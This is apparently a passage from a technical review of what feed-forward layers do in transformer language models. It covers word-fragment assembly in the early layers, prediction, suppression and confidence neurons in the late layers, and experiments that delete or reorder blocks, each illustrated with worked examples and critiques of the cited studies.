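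Some neurons look polysemantic because unrelated inputs activate them, but they promote the same output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in block 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

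Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If an output's meaning barely changes with depth, the low match rate in the lower layers, which Geva and colleagues left unexplained, more likely means that those neurons promote something other than the next word. The concept results of 2022 also suggest this. The inference is tentative, because "most layers" may not include the lowest ones, and Llama is a much newer model than the one from 2020.

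Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests why neurons might have less superposition than the residual stream. The stream has fewer dimensions than a layer has neurons and must carry everything later layers need, so compression is more useful there, while compressing the neurons as well would create too much interference. The phrase neurons in the early layers of Pythia are the obvious counterexample, unless they too have a common output that nobody has looked for.

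Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether its inputs are coherent, whether a short description fits it and whether it plays one causal role, and that a unit can pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron is an example. The original claim about depth relied on labels of "shallow" or "semantic" that were based only on inputs, and a student shown this neuron's passages about password crackers and the Gospels would have had trouble applying either label.

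## What do the earliest feed-forward layers do?

A language model's tokeniser builds its vocabulary from common strings of characters. A frequent word such as "table" gets its own token, while many rarer words are split into two or more fragments that may mean little by themselves. "Libertarian", for instance, can become "Liber" and "tarian". The embedding of "tarian" doesn't identify the word, and the feed-forward layer at that position has no information about "Liber" until attention brings some to that position.

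Detokenisation is the combining of fragments into one representation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 reported early neurons that responded to "Libertarian" as a whole. Examples like this show that some neurons near the input detect whole words, but not what attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to detokenisation. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two contributions.

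### Pairs of words that share a fragment

Busigin and Pinter took English words that have their own token and split them into fragments, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They then ran the model on both versions. Their score for success, which they call canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last fragment and at the whole word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In Llama 2-7B, which has 32 blocks, they measured canonicity after block 30, counting from 0.

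The score is a good guide to the model's behaviour. For the highest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest-scoring fifth. When "advanced" is split into "advance" and "d", which scores low, the model predicts "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" began "draft" or "diet".

Next, they paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a fragment. Some pairs shared the last fragment. For example, "poor", split into "po" and "or", scores 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scores 0.48. Any difference at the last fragment's position must have come from the first fragment through attention. Other pairs shared the first fragment, such as "folder" (0.94) and "food" (0.51), which both begin with "fo". Attention then brings almost the same information to the last fragment,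 and the outcome depends on how the model processes that fragment. There were more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

In the test, called activation patching, the researchers copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the final vector moved towards the successful word. A score of 0% means no movement, and 100% means the patched run came as close to "poor" as the successful run did.

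### Attention carries, the feed-forward layer combines

When the first fragments differed, patching the attention output of block 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. Patching a feed-forward layer closed at most 28%, in block 2. The attention effect is mostly specific to combining fragments into words, because the same patch closed only about 6% of the gap on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Three attention heads produced most of the effect. The vectors they wrote were barely aligned with the embedding of the whole word (average cosine similarity 0.053), so attention doesn't write that embedding directly.

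When the last fragments differed, the result was reversed. Patching attention in block 1 closed 1% of the gap, and patching the feed-forward layer closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a weak signal about the first fragment and that the feed-forward layer combines this signal with the last fragment. The feed-forward patch also made the model's top prediction match its top prediction for the successful word in 27% of cases, up from 2%.

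The evidence for attention's role is somewhat stronger than the evidence for combining fragments. The feed-forward output copied from "folder" into "food" includes the result of any combining, but also information about "lder" alone, which the "food" run lacks. Patching from an unrelated word closed only 12% of the gap, so the benefit depends on which word the patch comes from. A patch from a different word that ends in "lder" would show how much of the 53% depends on having both fragments.

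Ablation also suggests that the early feed-forward layers matter. Setting the output of block 1's feed-forward layer to zero at the last fragment lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in block 0 caused a similar drop. Ablating any one feed-forward layer after block 3 left the score above 0.93. Still, 0.78 is well above 0.65, the average for the worst fifth of splits, so other layers must also contribute or compensate for the missing one.

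### Does the layer look the word up?

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) had earlier given the feed-forward layers a more specific role. They proposed that attention first gathers a word's fragments and that feed-forward layers then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon" in their weights.

In an experiment on Llama 2-7B, researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They compared each feed-forward output at the last fragment with the model's input embeddings and identified the outputs that matched the whole word. These came from about 5% of layers, or one or two out of 32. Normally, the residual stream came to match the right word in 85% of cases. Removing the identified outputs cut this to 18%, while removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect.

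That test is partly circular, because the researchers removed whatever pointed towards the word and then checked whether the stream still pointed towards it. Their second test avoids this problem. When a country's name was split into two fragments, the model named the capital correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random feed-forward outputs and to 41% when they removed those that carried the country's name.

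Busigin and Pinter argue against a discrete lookup, in which the layer either finds a word or doesn't. They multiplied the output of block 1's feed-forward layer by factors from 0 to 4. The score rose from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1 and then declined, with no sudden step.

But a perfect lookup could produce the same curve, because scaling the layer's output changes only what happens after the lookup. Suppose the residual stream is (1, 0), the layer retrieves a stored vector (0, 1), and the whole word's vector points along (1, 1). Multiplying the retrieved vector by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 before adding it to the residual stream gives similarities to the word's vector of about 0.71, 0.95, 1 and 0.95. A better test would be to vary the layer's input gradually and look for a jump in its output. The two accounts may be similar anyway, since Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon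 "soft" and expect several vectors to combine into each word.

Kaplan and colleagues' results and the newer experiments seem to disagree about depth. Kaplan and colleagues found that feed-forward layers begin to retrieve words around layers 3–4, which is roughly where ablation stopped mattering in the newer experiments. One possible reason is that Kaplan and colleagues chose which layers to ablate separately for each word. If "eating" depends on one layer and "fastest" on another, ablating the same layer for every word will have a small average effect. The two measures also differ. Artificially split words came to resemble their own embeddings only from about layer 8, but by block 2 the stream already held most of the information that later layers needed to complete the process.

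### Why some models take longer

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families, with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, attention carried information and feed-forward layers combined it, but the depth at which this happened varied between models. The table gives the first block, counting from 0, after which patching the residual stream closed at least 80% of the gap.

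| How the model represents position | Models | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Learned position vectors | 5 | 5–10 | 11–17 |

These numbers describe whole blocks. A separate test covered feed-forward layers alone, replacing their outputs in successful runs with outputs from failed ones. The damage was greatest in the first few blocks of RoPE models and, in models with learned position vectors, mostly between blocks 5 and 12.

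The learned position vectors in models such as GPT-2 and OPT encode absolute position, whereas RoPE and ALiBi build the distance between tokens into the attention scores. Size, training data, tokeniser and activation function did not distinguish the fast models from the slow ones. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a RoPE model can identify the preceding token immediately, whereas a model with learned vectors must first compute which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation, and a direct test would require training models that are identical except for their position schemes.

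Some evidence suggests that the explanation is incomplete. Kamoda and colleagues examined the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model, and found that it already favours nearby tokens and tokens that belong together. For "tarian", one head gives its highest score to "Liber", and for "Jackson", another favours "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Yet in the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the stream after block 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. Perhaps a general preference for nearby tokens is too imprecise to select the one immediately before.

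Longer words need more depth, though not in proportion. In Llama 2-7B, words split into two fragments took until block 2, and words split into six took until block 6. The middle fragments help pass information along. Replacing the residual stream at all the middle positions with that of a failed run lowered the score by up to 9% for words in three fragments and 21% for words in five.

### Words that the tokeniser really splits

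All these results concern English words that also exist as single tokens, because the score is computed by comparing a split word with its single-token version. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no single-token version, and these are the words models most often have to rebuild from several tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues studied such words by taking the residual stream at the last fragment and inserting it into a prompt to repeat a word twice. Llama 2-7B reproduced 64% of the words from vectors taken at layers 5–7, even though it had never received such vectors as input, and 77% from at least one layer. The other 23% may be missing from the inner lexicon, or the model may represent them in a form that this prompt doesn't elicit. The experiment shows that early blocks rebuild many real words, but it doesn't separate the contribution of feed-forward layers from that of attention.

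A more extreme case is text split into single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the residual stream with the model's input embeddings to see how many of the tokens from normal tokenization reappeared. Gemma-2-9B recovered up to 97%, mostly in early blocks, and lost only 3.5 points of accuracy on a set of easy science questions. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest much later, and it lost 36 points. Removing the recovered words from the stream did the most harm when it began in the early blocks, so late recovery seems to help little. Blocking attention between the characters of a word in the first five blocks also reduced recovery. Yang and colleagues did not identify the neurons involved or ablate any feed-forward layer.

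### How much context do early layers use?

If early layers mainly assemble words, distant text should have little effect on their output. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested this by running a model on a long passage and then on only its last few tokens. They compared the final token's residual streams from the two runs, after subtracting the average stream so that components common to all tokens wouldn't inflate the similarity.

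With five tokens of context, the streams were much more alike in early layers than in later ones. The similarity fell gradually up to about layer 10 and then levelled off. It was below 1 from the start, so even the earliest layers use some distant context. The team calls this a "soft specialisation". Even after layer 0, keeping five tokens gave much higher similarity than keeping only the current one, which suggests that early streams are not similar simply because they still consist mostly of the current token's embedding.

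The pattern was strongest for tokens made of letters, which include word fragments. Punctuation marks and common words such as "the" depended more on distant text, even after layer 0 with ten tokens of context. One explanation the team offers is that a common word needs no assembly, so the model can begin longer-range processing there immediately. These measurements cover the whole residual stream, and the sensitivity to distant text must originate in attention.

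A feed-forward layer can change how much each token contributes to a vector that attention has already mixed. Suppose that "beginning" is split into the tokens "begin" and "ning", and that the vector at "ning" contains one part from each. If the neurons that fire respond mostly to the part from "begin", the layer's output will depend more on "begin" than its input did. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2024) by splitting each vector into contributions from the different tokens, before and after the feed-forward layer.

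Feed-forward layers changed the weighting of context most in layers 3 and 9–11 of the 12-block BERT (counting from 1) and in the shallow layers of GPT-2. In GPT-2's first layer, the pairs that the feed-forward layer strengthened most included "stud" with "ies" and "begin" with "ning". These pairs fit the account of word building, and the analysis isolates the feed-forward layer's effect. However, one of the researchers labelled only the top 50 pairs per layer. The strong effects in BERT's upper layers also show that feed-forward layers reweight context later in the model as well.

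The next two steps undo much of this reweighting. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer is more than twice as long as the layer's output, so adding the two dilutes the change. The rescaling that follows shrinks the few dimensions where the change was concentrated. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the dilution was weaker in GPT-2's early layers, which makes it more plausible that the reweighting there reaches later layers.

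### Other functions near the input

Researchers can indirectly test how much early layers do besides assembling familiar phrases by giving a model another way to assemble them. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a module called Engram that uses the last few tokens to look up a stored vector in a large table. A gate reduces the vector's contribution when it doesn't fit the context. A 27-billion-parameter model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU and 5.0 points higher on the reasoning test BBH than a model without the table that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation.

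Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to early layers no longer having to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more depth for other work. In their tests, the module also helped more when they placed it early. The interpretation is plausible, but higher scores don't show which function the early feed-forward layers stopped performing, and the table itself adds knowledge. DeepSeek has since used the design in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), that model has the modules in blocks 2 and 15, so lookup is not confined to the start of the network.

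In GPT-2 Small, some neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to general properties of the surrounding text rather than building words. *positional kernels of attention heads* describes attention heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. Together, these heads produce a rough summary of which words have appeared nearby, regardless of order, and the neurons take this summary as input. These neurons may partly explain why the similarity in the Google DeepMind test was below 1 even near the input.

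Some early neurons track position, which doesn't fit the word-building account neatly either. Voita and colleagues found such neurons even in a small model they had trained without positional encoding, so feed-forward layers can help to create positional information as well as use it. They suggest that the first third of the network uses position to detect local patterns and the rest uses it for longer contexts. If so, some positional neurons may help with word building, but none of these studies tested this by removing them.

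The function of the first feed-forward layer, in block 0, is particularly unclear. In Llama 2-7B, ablating it harmed word building about as much as ablating the one in block 1, but patching any component of block 0 had no effect when the first fragments differed, so the layer probably doesn't combine fragments. It may convert each token's embedding into a form that later layers can use, which would also help to explain why deleting the first block does so much damage to models in general.

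## What do the last feed-forward layers do?

Vocabulary projection is much more informative about late neurons than about early ones, because after the last feed-forward layer the model only rescales the residual stream before computing token scores. However, this rescaling matters a great deal for a few neurons.

### Raising and lowering scores

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by how their effects are distributed across the vocabulary. They compared each neuron's value vector with every token's output embedding, which gave one number per token, and measured the skew and kurtosis of these numbers. Both measures use the number of standard deviations each value lies above or below the mean. Skew is the average cube of these deviations, so its sign shows whether the extreme values are high or low. Kurtosis is the average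 fourth power, which is large when a few tokens lie far from all the others. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Take an invented vocabulary of 100 tokens, four of which are years.

| Effect on token scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the four years by 5 | 0.96 | 4.7 | 23 | Prediction |
| Lowers the four years by 5 | 0.96 | −4.7 | 23 | Suppression |
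| Raises 50 tokens by 2, lowers the other 50 by 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

For the prediction neuron, the mean effect is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so the effect on each year is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 4.9 is about 576, and since years make up 4% of the vocabulary, the kurtosis is about 23. The real neurons included one that raised the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, one that lowered the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket, and one that separated tokens beginning with a space from the rest.

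Gurnee and colleagues applied these measures to five copies of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-block model, trained from different random starting points. From about halfway up, prediction neurons became more common with depth. At the very end, the mix shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. The pattern was much the same in all five copies. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for its input and output embeddings, which might have produced the pattern artificially. The researchers therefore also tested five Pythia models, which have separate matrices, and found largely the same pattern.

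This survey covers only feed-forward neurons, but it relies on their weights alone, which don't show when a neuron fires. The labels are also less reliable in newer models with gated layers, where a negative activation makes a prediction neuron act as a suppression neuron.

The neurons that suppressed years fired far more often when the next token really was a year, so they don't seem to serve mainly to rule out wrong answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better estimate than any one of them. Suppose that prediction neurons push the probability of a year up to 90% in contexts where a year follows only 80% of the time. Training minimises the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A suppression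 neuron that brings the probability down to 80% makes the model less sure of the right answer in most of these cases, but it cuts the average loss from about 0.54 to 0.50.

The researchers based this suggestion on when the neurons fire and did not test it by ablation. In 2022, Geva and colleagues had noticed score-lowering neurons in the last few layers, which fits the suggestion.

### Changing confidence through the final normalisation

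One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium seemed to have little effect on the model's output, though its weights were among the largest. Its value vector changed the token scores more uniformly than any other neuron's, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But training penalises large weights, so a useless neuron's weights should have shrunk. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at high values, the probabilities became more even, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They called it an entropy neuron, since entropy measures how evenly probability is spread. Other papers call such neurons confidence neurons.

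Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Just before computing token scores, GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the residual stream and divides it by its standard deviation. Ferrando and colleagues describe this step geometrically as moving every vector onto a sphere of fixed size. If a neuron makes the vector longer in one direction, the rescaling shrinks it in all the others. If the output embeddings have almost no component in that direction, the differences between token scores all shrink together.

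We can illustrate this by adding a third dimension to the "tea" and "milk" model and setting both tokens' embeddings to zero in that dimension. For simplicity, the model uses Llama's variant of normalisation, which divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries.

- The stream is (3, 1, 0) and the divisor is √(10/3) ≈ 1.83. The scores are 1.64 for "tea" and 0.55 for "milk", so "tea" has a probability of 75%.
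- A neuron adds (0, 0, 5), and the divisor rises to √(35/3) ≈ 3.42. The scores fall to 0.88 and 0.29, and the probability of "tea" falls to 64%.

"Tea" is still the top prediction, but by a smaller margin. If the divisor had stayed at 1.83, the neuron would have had no effect. Vocabulary projection treats the scaling as fixed, so it misses these neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues used the same comparison as a test, replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it constant. In GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of their effect, but no significant difference for 100 random neurons. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions, and those dimensions have almost no direct influence on the scores. Changes in the divisor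 accounted for about 80% of such neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

The strongest of the six, neuron 2378, responds to repeated text. When a 100-token passage occurs twice in a row, the model becomes very confident during the second occurrence because it can copy from the first. The researchers stopped the neuron's activation during the second occurrence from rising above its average on the first. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less confident there. In ordinary text with repeated phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and limits it when the model is confidently wrong. Attention drives this response. Disabling three attention heads in blocks 5 and 6 that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close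 to its level on the first occurrence.

Other neurons in the last layer change confidence more directly, by moving the prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

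Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed the proposed mechanism altogether. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they fine-tuned GPT-2 models until they could replace the varying divisor with a constant. Ablating any of the top three confidence neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the converted model. The converted model was also overconfident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53. These results are strong evidence that the neurons work through normalisation, although fine-tuning weakened them somewhat even in a control model that kept its normalisation. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence also has other causes.

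### Confidence neurons in newer models

The GPT-2 results have been replicated in models as recent as the Llama 3 family (2024), but less clearly. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched the last layers of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B for neurons that barely affect the scores directly and write into directions the output embeddings don't use. They found some in each model. In Llama-3-8B, however, these neurons had lower weights than others, whereas in GPT-2 their unusually high weights had drawn attention to them.

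They then tested whether the neurons limit copying, using prompts that state a falsehood and begin to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Fixing 12 neurons at their average values changed Phi-1.5's answer to this prompt from "English" to "Japanese". Ablating them this way switched only 0.4% of the answers that had come from the model's own knowledge to the prompt's version, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In Mistral and Pythia, the overall effect was harder to distinguish from that of ablating random neurons. The experiments support a small role for these neurons in limiting copying. They also show that "without changing the ranking" is only approximately true, since ablating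 the neurons sometimes changes the top answer.

Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models, and entropy neurons might contribute to this difference. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in base and chat versions of Llama and Mistral models. The two versions had largely the same neurons with very similar weights, and Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That doesn't quite follow, because they compared only weights, and the same neuron can fire more or less strongly after earlier layers have changed. They also considered only neurons with large weights, which may have excluded the relevant ones in Llama 3.1 if it resembles Llama 3 in this respect.

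### A detailed account of one last layer

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tries to describe the whole last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small (block 11, counting from 0). Balogh names 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Seven are "consensus" neurons, which are active on most tokens of ordinary text and are each associated with a different feature of language, such as lists or concrete references. The other 20 include an "exception" neuron, number 2123, which is strongly active on about 11% of tokens. Balogh sorts these 20 into three groups by how often they fire together with neuron 2123.

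| Group | Neurons | Function proposed by Balogh | Share of output length | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Favour words such as "the" and "and" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Lower wrong candidates, repair split words | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. Zeroing all 20 named neurons raised it by 2.1%. Removing the whole layer raised it by 16.9% in an earlier paper on the same model, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026). The named neurons therefore account for a small part of what the layer contributes, and most of the rest presumably comes from the roughly 3,040 neurons that Balogh describes as not individually readable. Zeroing the exception neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh treats this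 neuron as indicating the layer's state rather than controlling it.

The number of active consensus neurons predicts how the layer affects the correct token. The table combines results from both papers, which used separate samples of Wikipedia text.

| Consensus neurons active | Layer's effect on the correct token's probability | Tokens behind that figure | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
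| 0 | +0.187 | 206 | 43.3% |
| 4 | +0.014 | 12,617 | 19.1% |
| 5 | −0.004 | 34,155 | 17.6% |
| 7 | −0.020 | 77,950 | 10.1% |

Balogh concludes that the layer helps on unusual tokens and hurts on ordinary ones, and that a model might do better skipping it when all seven neurons are active. But the last column shows that even then, removing the layer makes predictions worse by the measure the model was trained on.

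The two columns can differ because the loss depends on the logarithm of the correct token's probability. Lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.88 adds about 0.02 to the loss, while raising another correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 subtracts about 0.69, enough to offset 30 such reductions. A layer that makes many confident predictions slightly less confident and raises the probability of a few unlikely correct tokens can therefore lower the average probability of the correct token and still reduce the loss. With all seven consensus neurons active, the layer also moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times.

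This looks much like the hedging that Stolfo and colleagues described. Four of Balogh's 27 neurons (2123, 2910, 584 and 2378) are among the six entropy neurons in their study of the same layer. Balogh doesn't discuss the overlap, but it affects how to interpret the proposed functions. Balogh describes 584 and 2378 as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates, whereas ablations of 2378 show that it makes the whole prediction less confident. Two of the five core neurons are also entropy neurons. Their supposed preference for words like "the" may be a poor guide to what they do, since they act mainly through the normalisation.

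### Does the last layer supply facts?

Balogh also tested whether the layer's unnamed neurons contain facts, using 160 prompts, each with a particular answer. The sum of these neurons' contributions, scaled by their actual activations, ranked the answer in the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of these had few alternative completions, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". For the capital of France, the sum ranked "Paris" 6,092nd, though the full model ranked it only fifth.

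This is good evidence that the layer doesn't produce most answers by itself, but weaker evidence that it has no factual content. Suppose the layer adds 2 to the score of "Paris", 1 to the score of "Lyon", the closest competitor, and 3 to the scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens that already score very low. "Paris" would rank in the thousands by the layer's contribution alone, yet the layer would still have raised its score relative to "Lyon".

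A second experiment tested a gradient-based method for finding the neurons that store a fact. Balogh applied it to the last layer for 20 prompts and zeroed the top 20 neurons for each. The answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. It should have fallen if these neurons stored the facts. The method also kept selecting the same neurons for unrelated facts, such as those about Paris, Jupiter and gold. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, so they are unlikely to store any one fact.

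The actual function of these neurons is less certain. Balogh argues that they promote common function words and so obscure a fact that attention has already supplied. But at least one of the eight, neuron 2910, is a confidence neuron, and removing neurons that lower the model's confidence would also make a leading answer more probable. Several of the eight are active on most tokens, so setting them to zero also removes a large constant output that the model relies on. Replacing them with their average activations would be a better test, particularly in GPT-2, where the choice between the two methods often affects the results.

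### Would a larger model have the same structure?

Balogh argues that this arrangement appears only in the last layer, where the model can make its final adjustment to the prediction, and predicts that deeper models will also have it in their last layer. The evidence for the first claim is doubtful. An automated search of the earlier layers found no group of neurons that fired together nearly as consistently as the core, but the same search also failed to find the core in the last layer. Its highest overlap score there was 0.123, compared with 0.998 for the group that Balogh had already identified. The search could therefore have missed similar groups in the earlier layers too.

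The two papers also differ on how often the exception neuron's activation exceeds 1.0. The earlier one reports 6.2% of tokens and the later one 11.3%, although both used about half a million tokens from the same collection. The largest benefit, +0.187, is based on only 206 tokens. All of these results come from one author, who tested a single 124-million-parameter model from 2019 only on encyclopedia text.

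The prediction about deeper models is still untested. Balogh found little or no sign of the pattern in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but looked only at neurons with the same numbers as those in GPT-2 Small. These numbers are arbitrary and don't correspond between separately trained models. In addition, the layer Balogh examined in GPT-2 Medium was in block 11, halfway up the model. A fair test would need to identify the groups of neurons separately in each model, search every layer in the same way, and redefine "active" for gated layers. So far, researchers have found only one part of the arrangement, the confidence neurons, in the last layers of larger models. They identified these neurons by their effect on the scores, not by their numbers.

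## Which feed-forward layers can a model do without?

One way to find out whether a layer matters is to delete it and measure how much worse the model gets. Veit and colleagues did this in 2016 with residual networks, image-recognition models that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running vector. The networks still worked well with a layer removed. Belrose, Furman and colleagues repeated the experiment on transformers in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Only the first block was crucial, and deleting any other single block barely raised perplexity.

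Other researchers deleted blocks to make models smaller. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues found that, with a little extra training afterwards, they could remove up to half the blocks of some open models before scores on question-answering tests fell much. All these experiments suggest that models have more blocks than they need, but because they removed whole blocks, they don't show whether the feed-forward layers in particular are expendable.

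### Deleting and swapping blocks

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested two interventions at every depth, using a million tokens of varied text. The June 2025 revision covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Deletion zero-ablates a whole block, and swapping runs two neighbouring blocks in the opposite order. In a model with four blocks, deleting the third gives 1-2-4, and swapping the middle two gives 1-3-2-4.

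The models retained 72–95% of their original accuracy on the most likely next token, except when the intervention was near the first or last layer. The main experiments measure accuracy as the share of tokens for which the altered model's top prediction matches the intact model's, so at the lower end of the range, a single intervention changed more than a quarter of the top predictions. This effect is not negligible, though it is smaller than the effect of intervening at the first block.

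Deleting or swapping the first block ruined the predictions of every model. The models spread their probability thinly over the vocabulary rather than concentrating it on one token. Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in some models, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

In the middle layers, swapping neighbouring blocks did less harm than deleting a block. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some neighbouring blocks can work in either order. Swaps would also do less harm if each block changed the residual stream only slightly, because both blocks would still contribute and each would receive nearly its usual input.

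The researchers suggest that the first block is important because it is an extension of the embedding. Later blocks never received raw embeddings during training, so they can't process them when the first block is removed. The researchers also say that the first block depends only on the current token, but this can't be strictly true. The block has an attention layer, and the Google DeepMind experiment on shortened passages found that distant text had some influence even there.

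Lad and colleagues report no ablation of feed-forward layers alone, so we can't tell from their deletions how much of this importance belongs to the first feed-forward layer. Experiments described earlier provide better evidence. The first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small mattered more for factual recall than any other component, and zeroing the first feed-forward layer of Llama 2-7B impaired word building.

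They did, however, compare the outputs of feed-forward layers before and after swaps in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the middle of these models, a feed-forward layer moved one place earlier produced an output more like that of the layer it replaced than like its own usual output. But from about halfway up, a moved layer kept producing roughly its usual output, which was nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs.

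This suggests that middle feed-forward layers partly overlap in function and that later ones are more specialised. But the evidence comes from only two models, and similar outputs may have different effects. Unlike the standard design, Pythia also runs each block's attention and feed-forward layers in parallel, so neither receives the other's output until the next block.

### Four proposed stages

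Lad and colleagues combined the deletions with other measurements and proposed that models process text in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Damage from deleting the first block, attention to nearby tokens | Whole blocks, attention |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings in context | Probe accuracy peaks near the middle | Residual stream |
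| Prediction ensembling | Turn meanings into candidates for the next token | Vocabulary projections become more confident, prediction neurons appear | Residual stream, feed-forward weights |
| Residual sharpening | Remove irrelevant features and settle the prediction | Suppression neurons appear, feed-forward outputs grow longer | Feed-forward weights and outputs |

The probes for the second stage had to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early blocks, peaked around the middle and then fell. Even the best models reached only a little over 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Vocabulary projections of the residual stream were still very uncertain at this depth. The researchers infer that the stream contains meanings before the model has used them to choose a next token.

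For the last two stages, they counted feed-forward neurons using the classification that Gurnee and colleagues developed for GPT-2. Prediction neurons, which raise the scores of a few tokens, began to appear around the midpoint and were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumbered them in the final blocks. Both types were a minority in every layer. At their most common, prediction neurons made up no more than about 3% of a layer's neurons in GPT-2, 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi.

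The neuron counts are the part of the scheme most directly about feed-forward layers, and the same order appeared in all five model families. The counts are less informative for Llama and Qwen, which use gated neurons, because a gated neuron's effect depends on the sign of its activation.

Feed-forward outputs also grew longer towards the end in all 16 models. The residual stream gets longer with depth too, so longer outputs don't by themselves show that the late layers have more influence. Adding a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100 changes its direction less than adding a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 5. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts found that attention and feed-forward layers in the second half of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 contributed much less, relative to the stream, than those in the first half.

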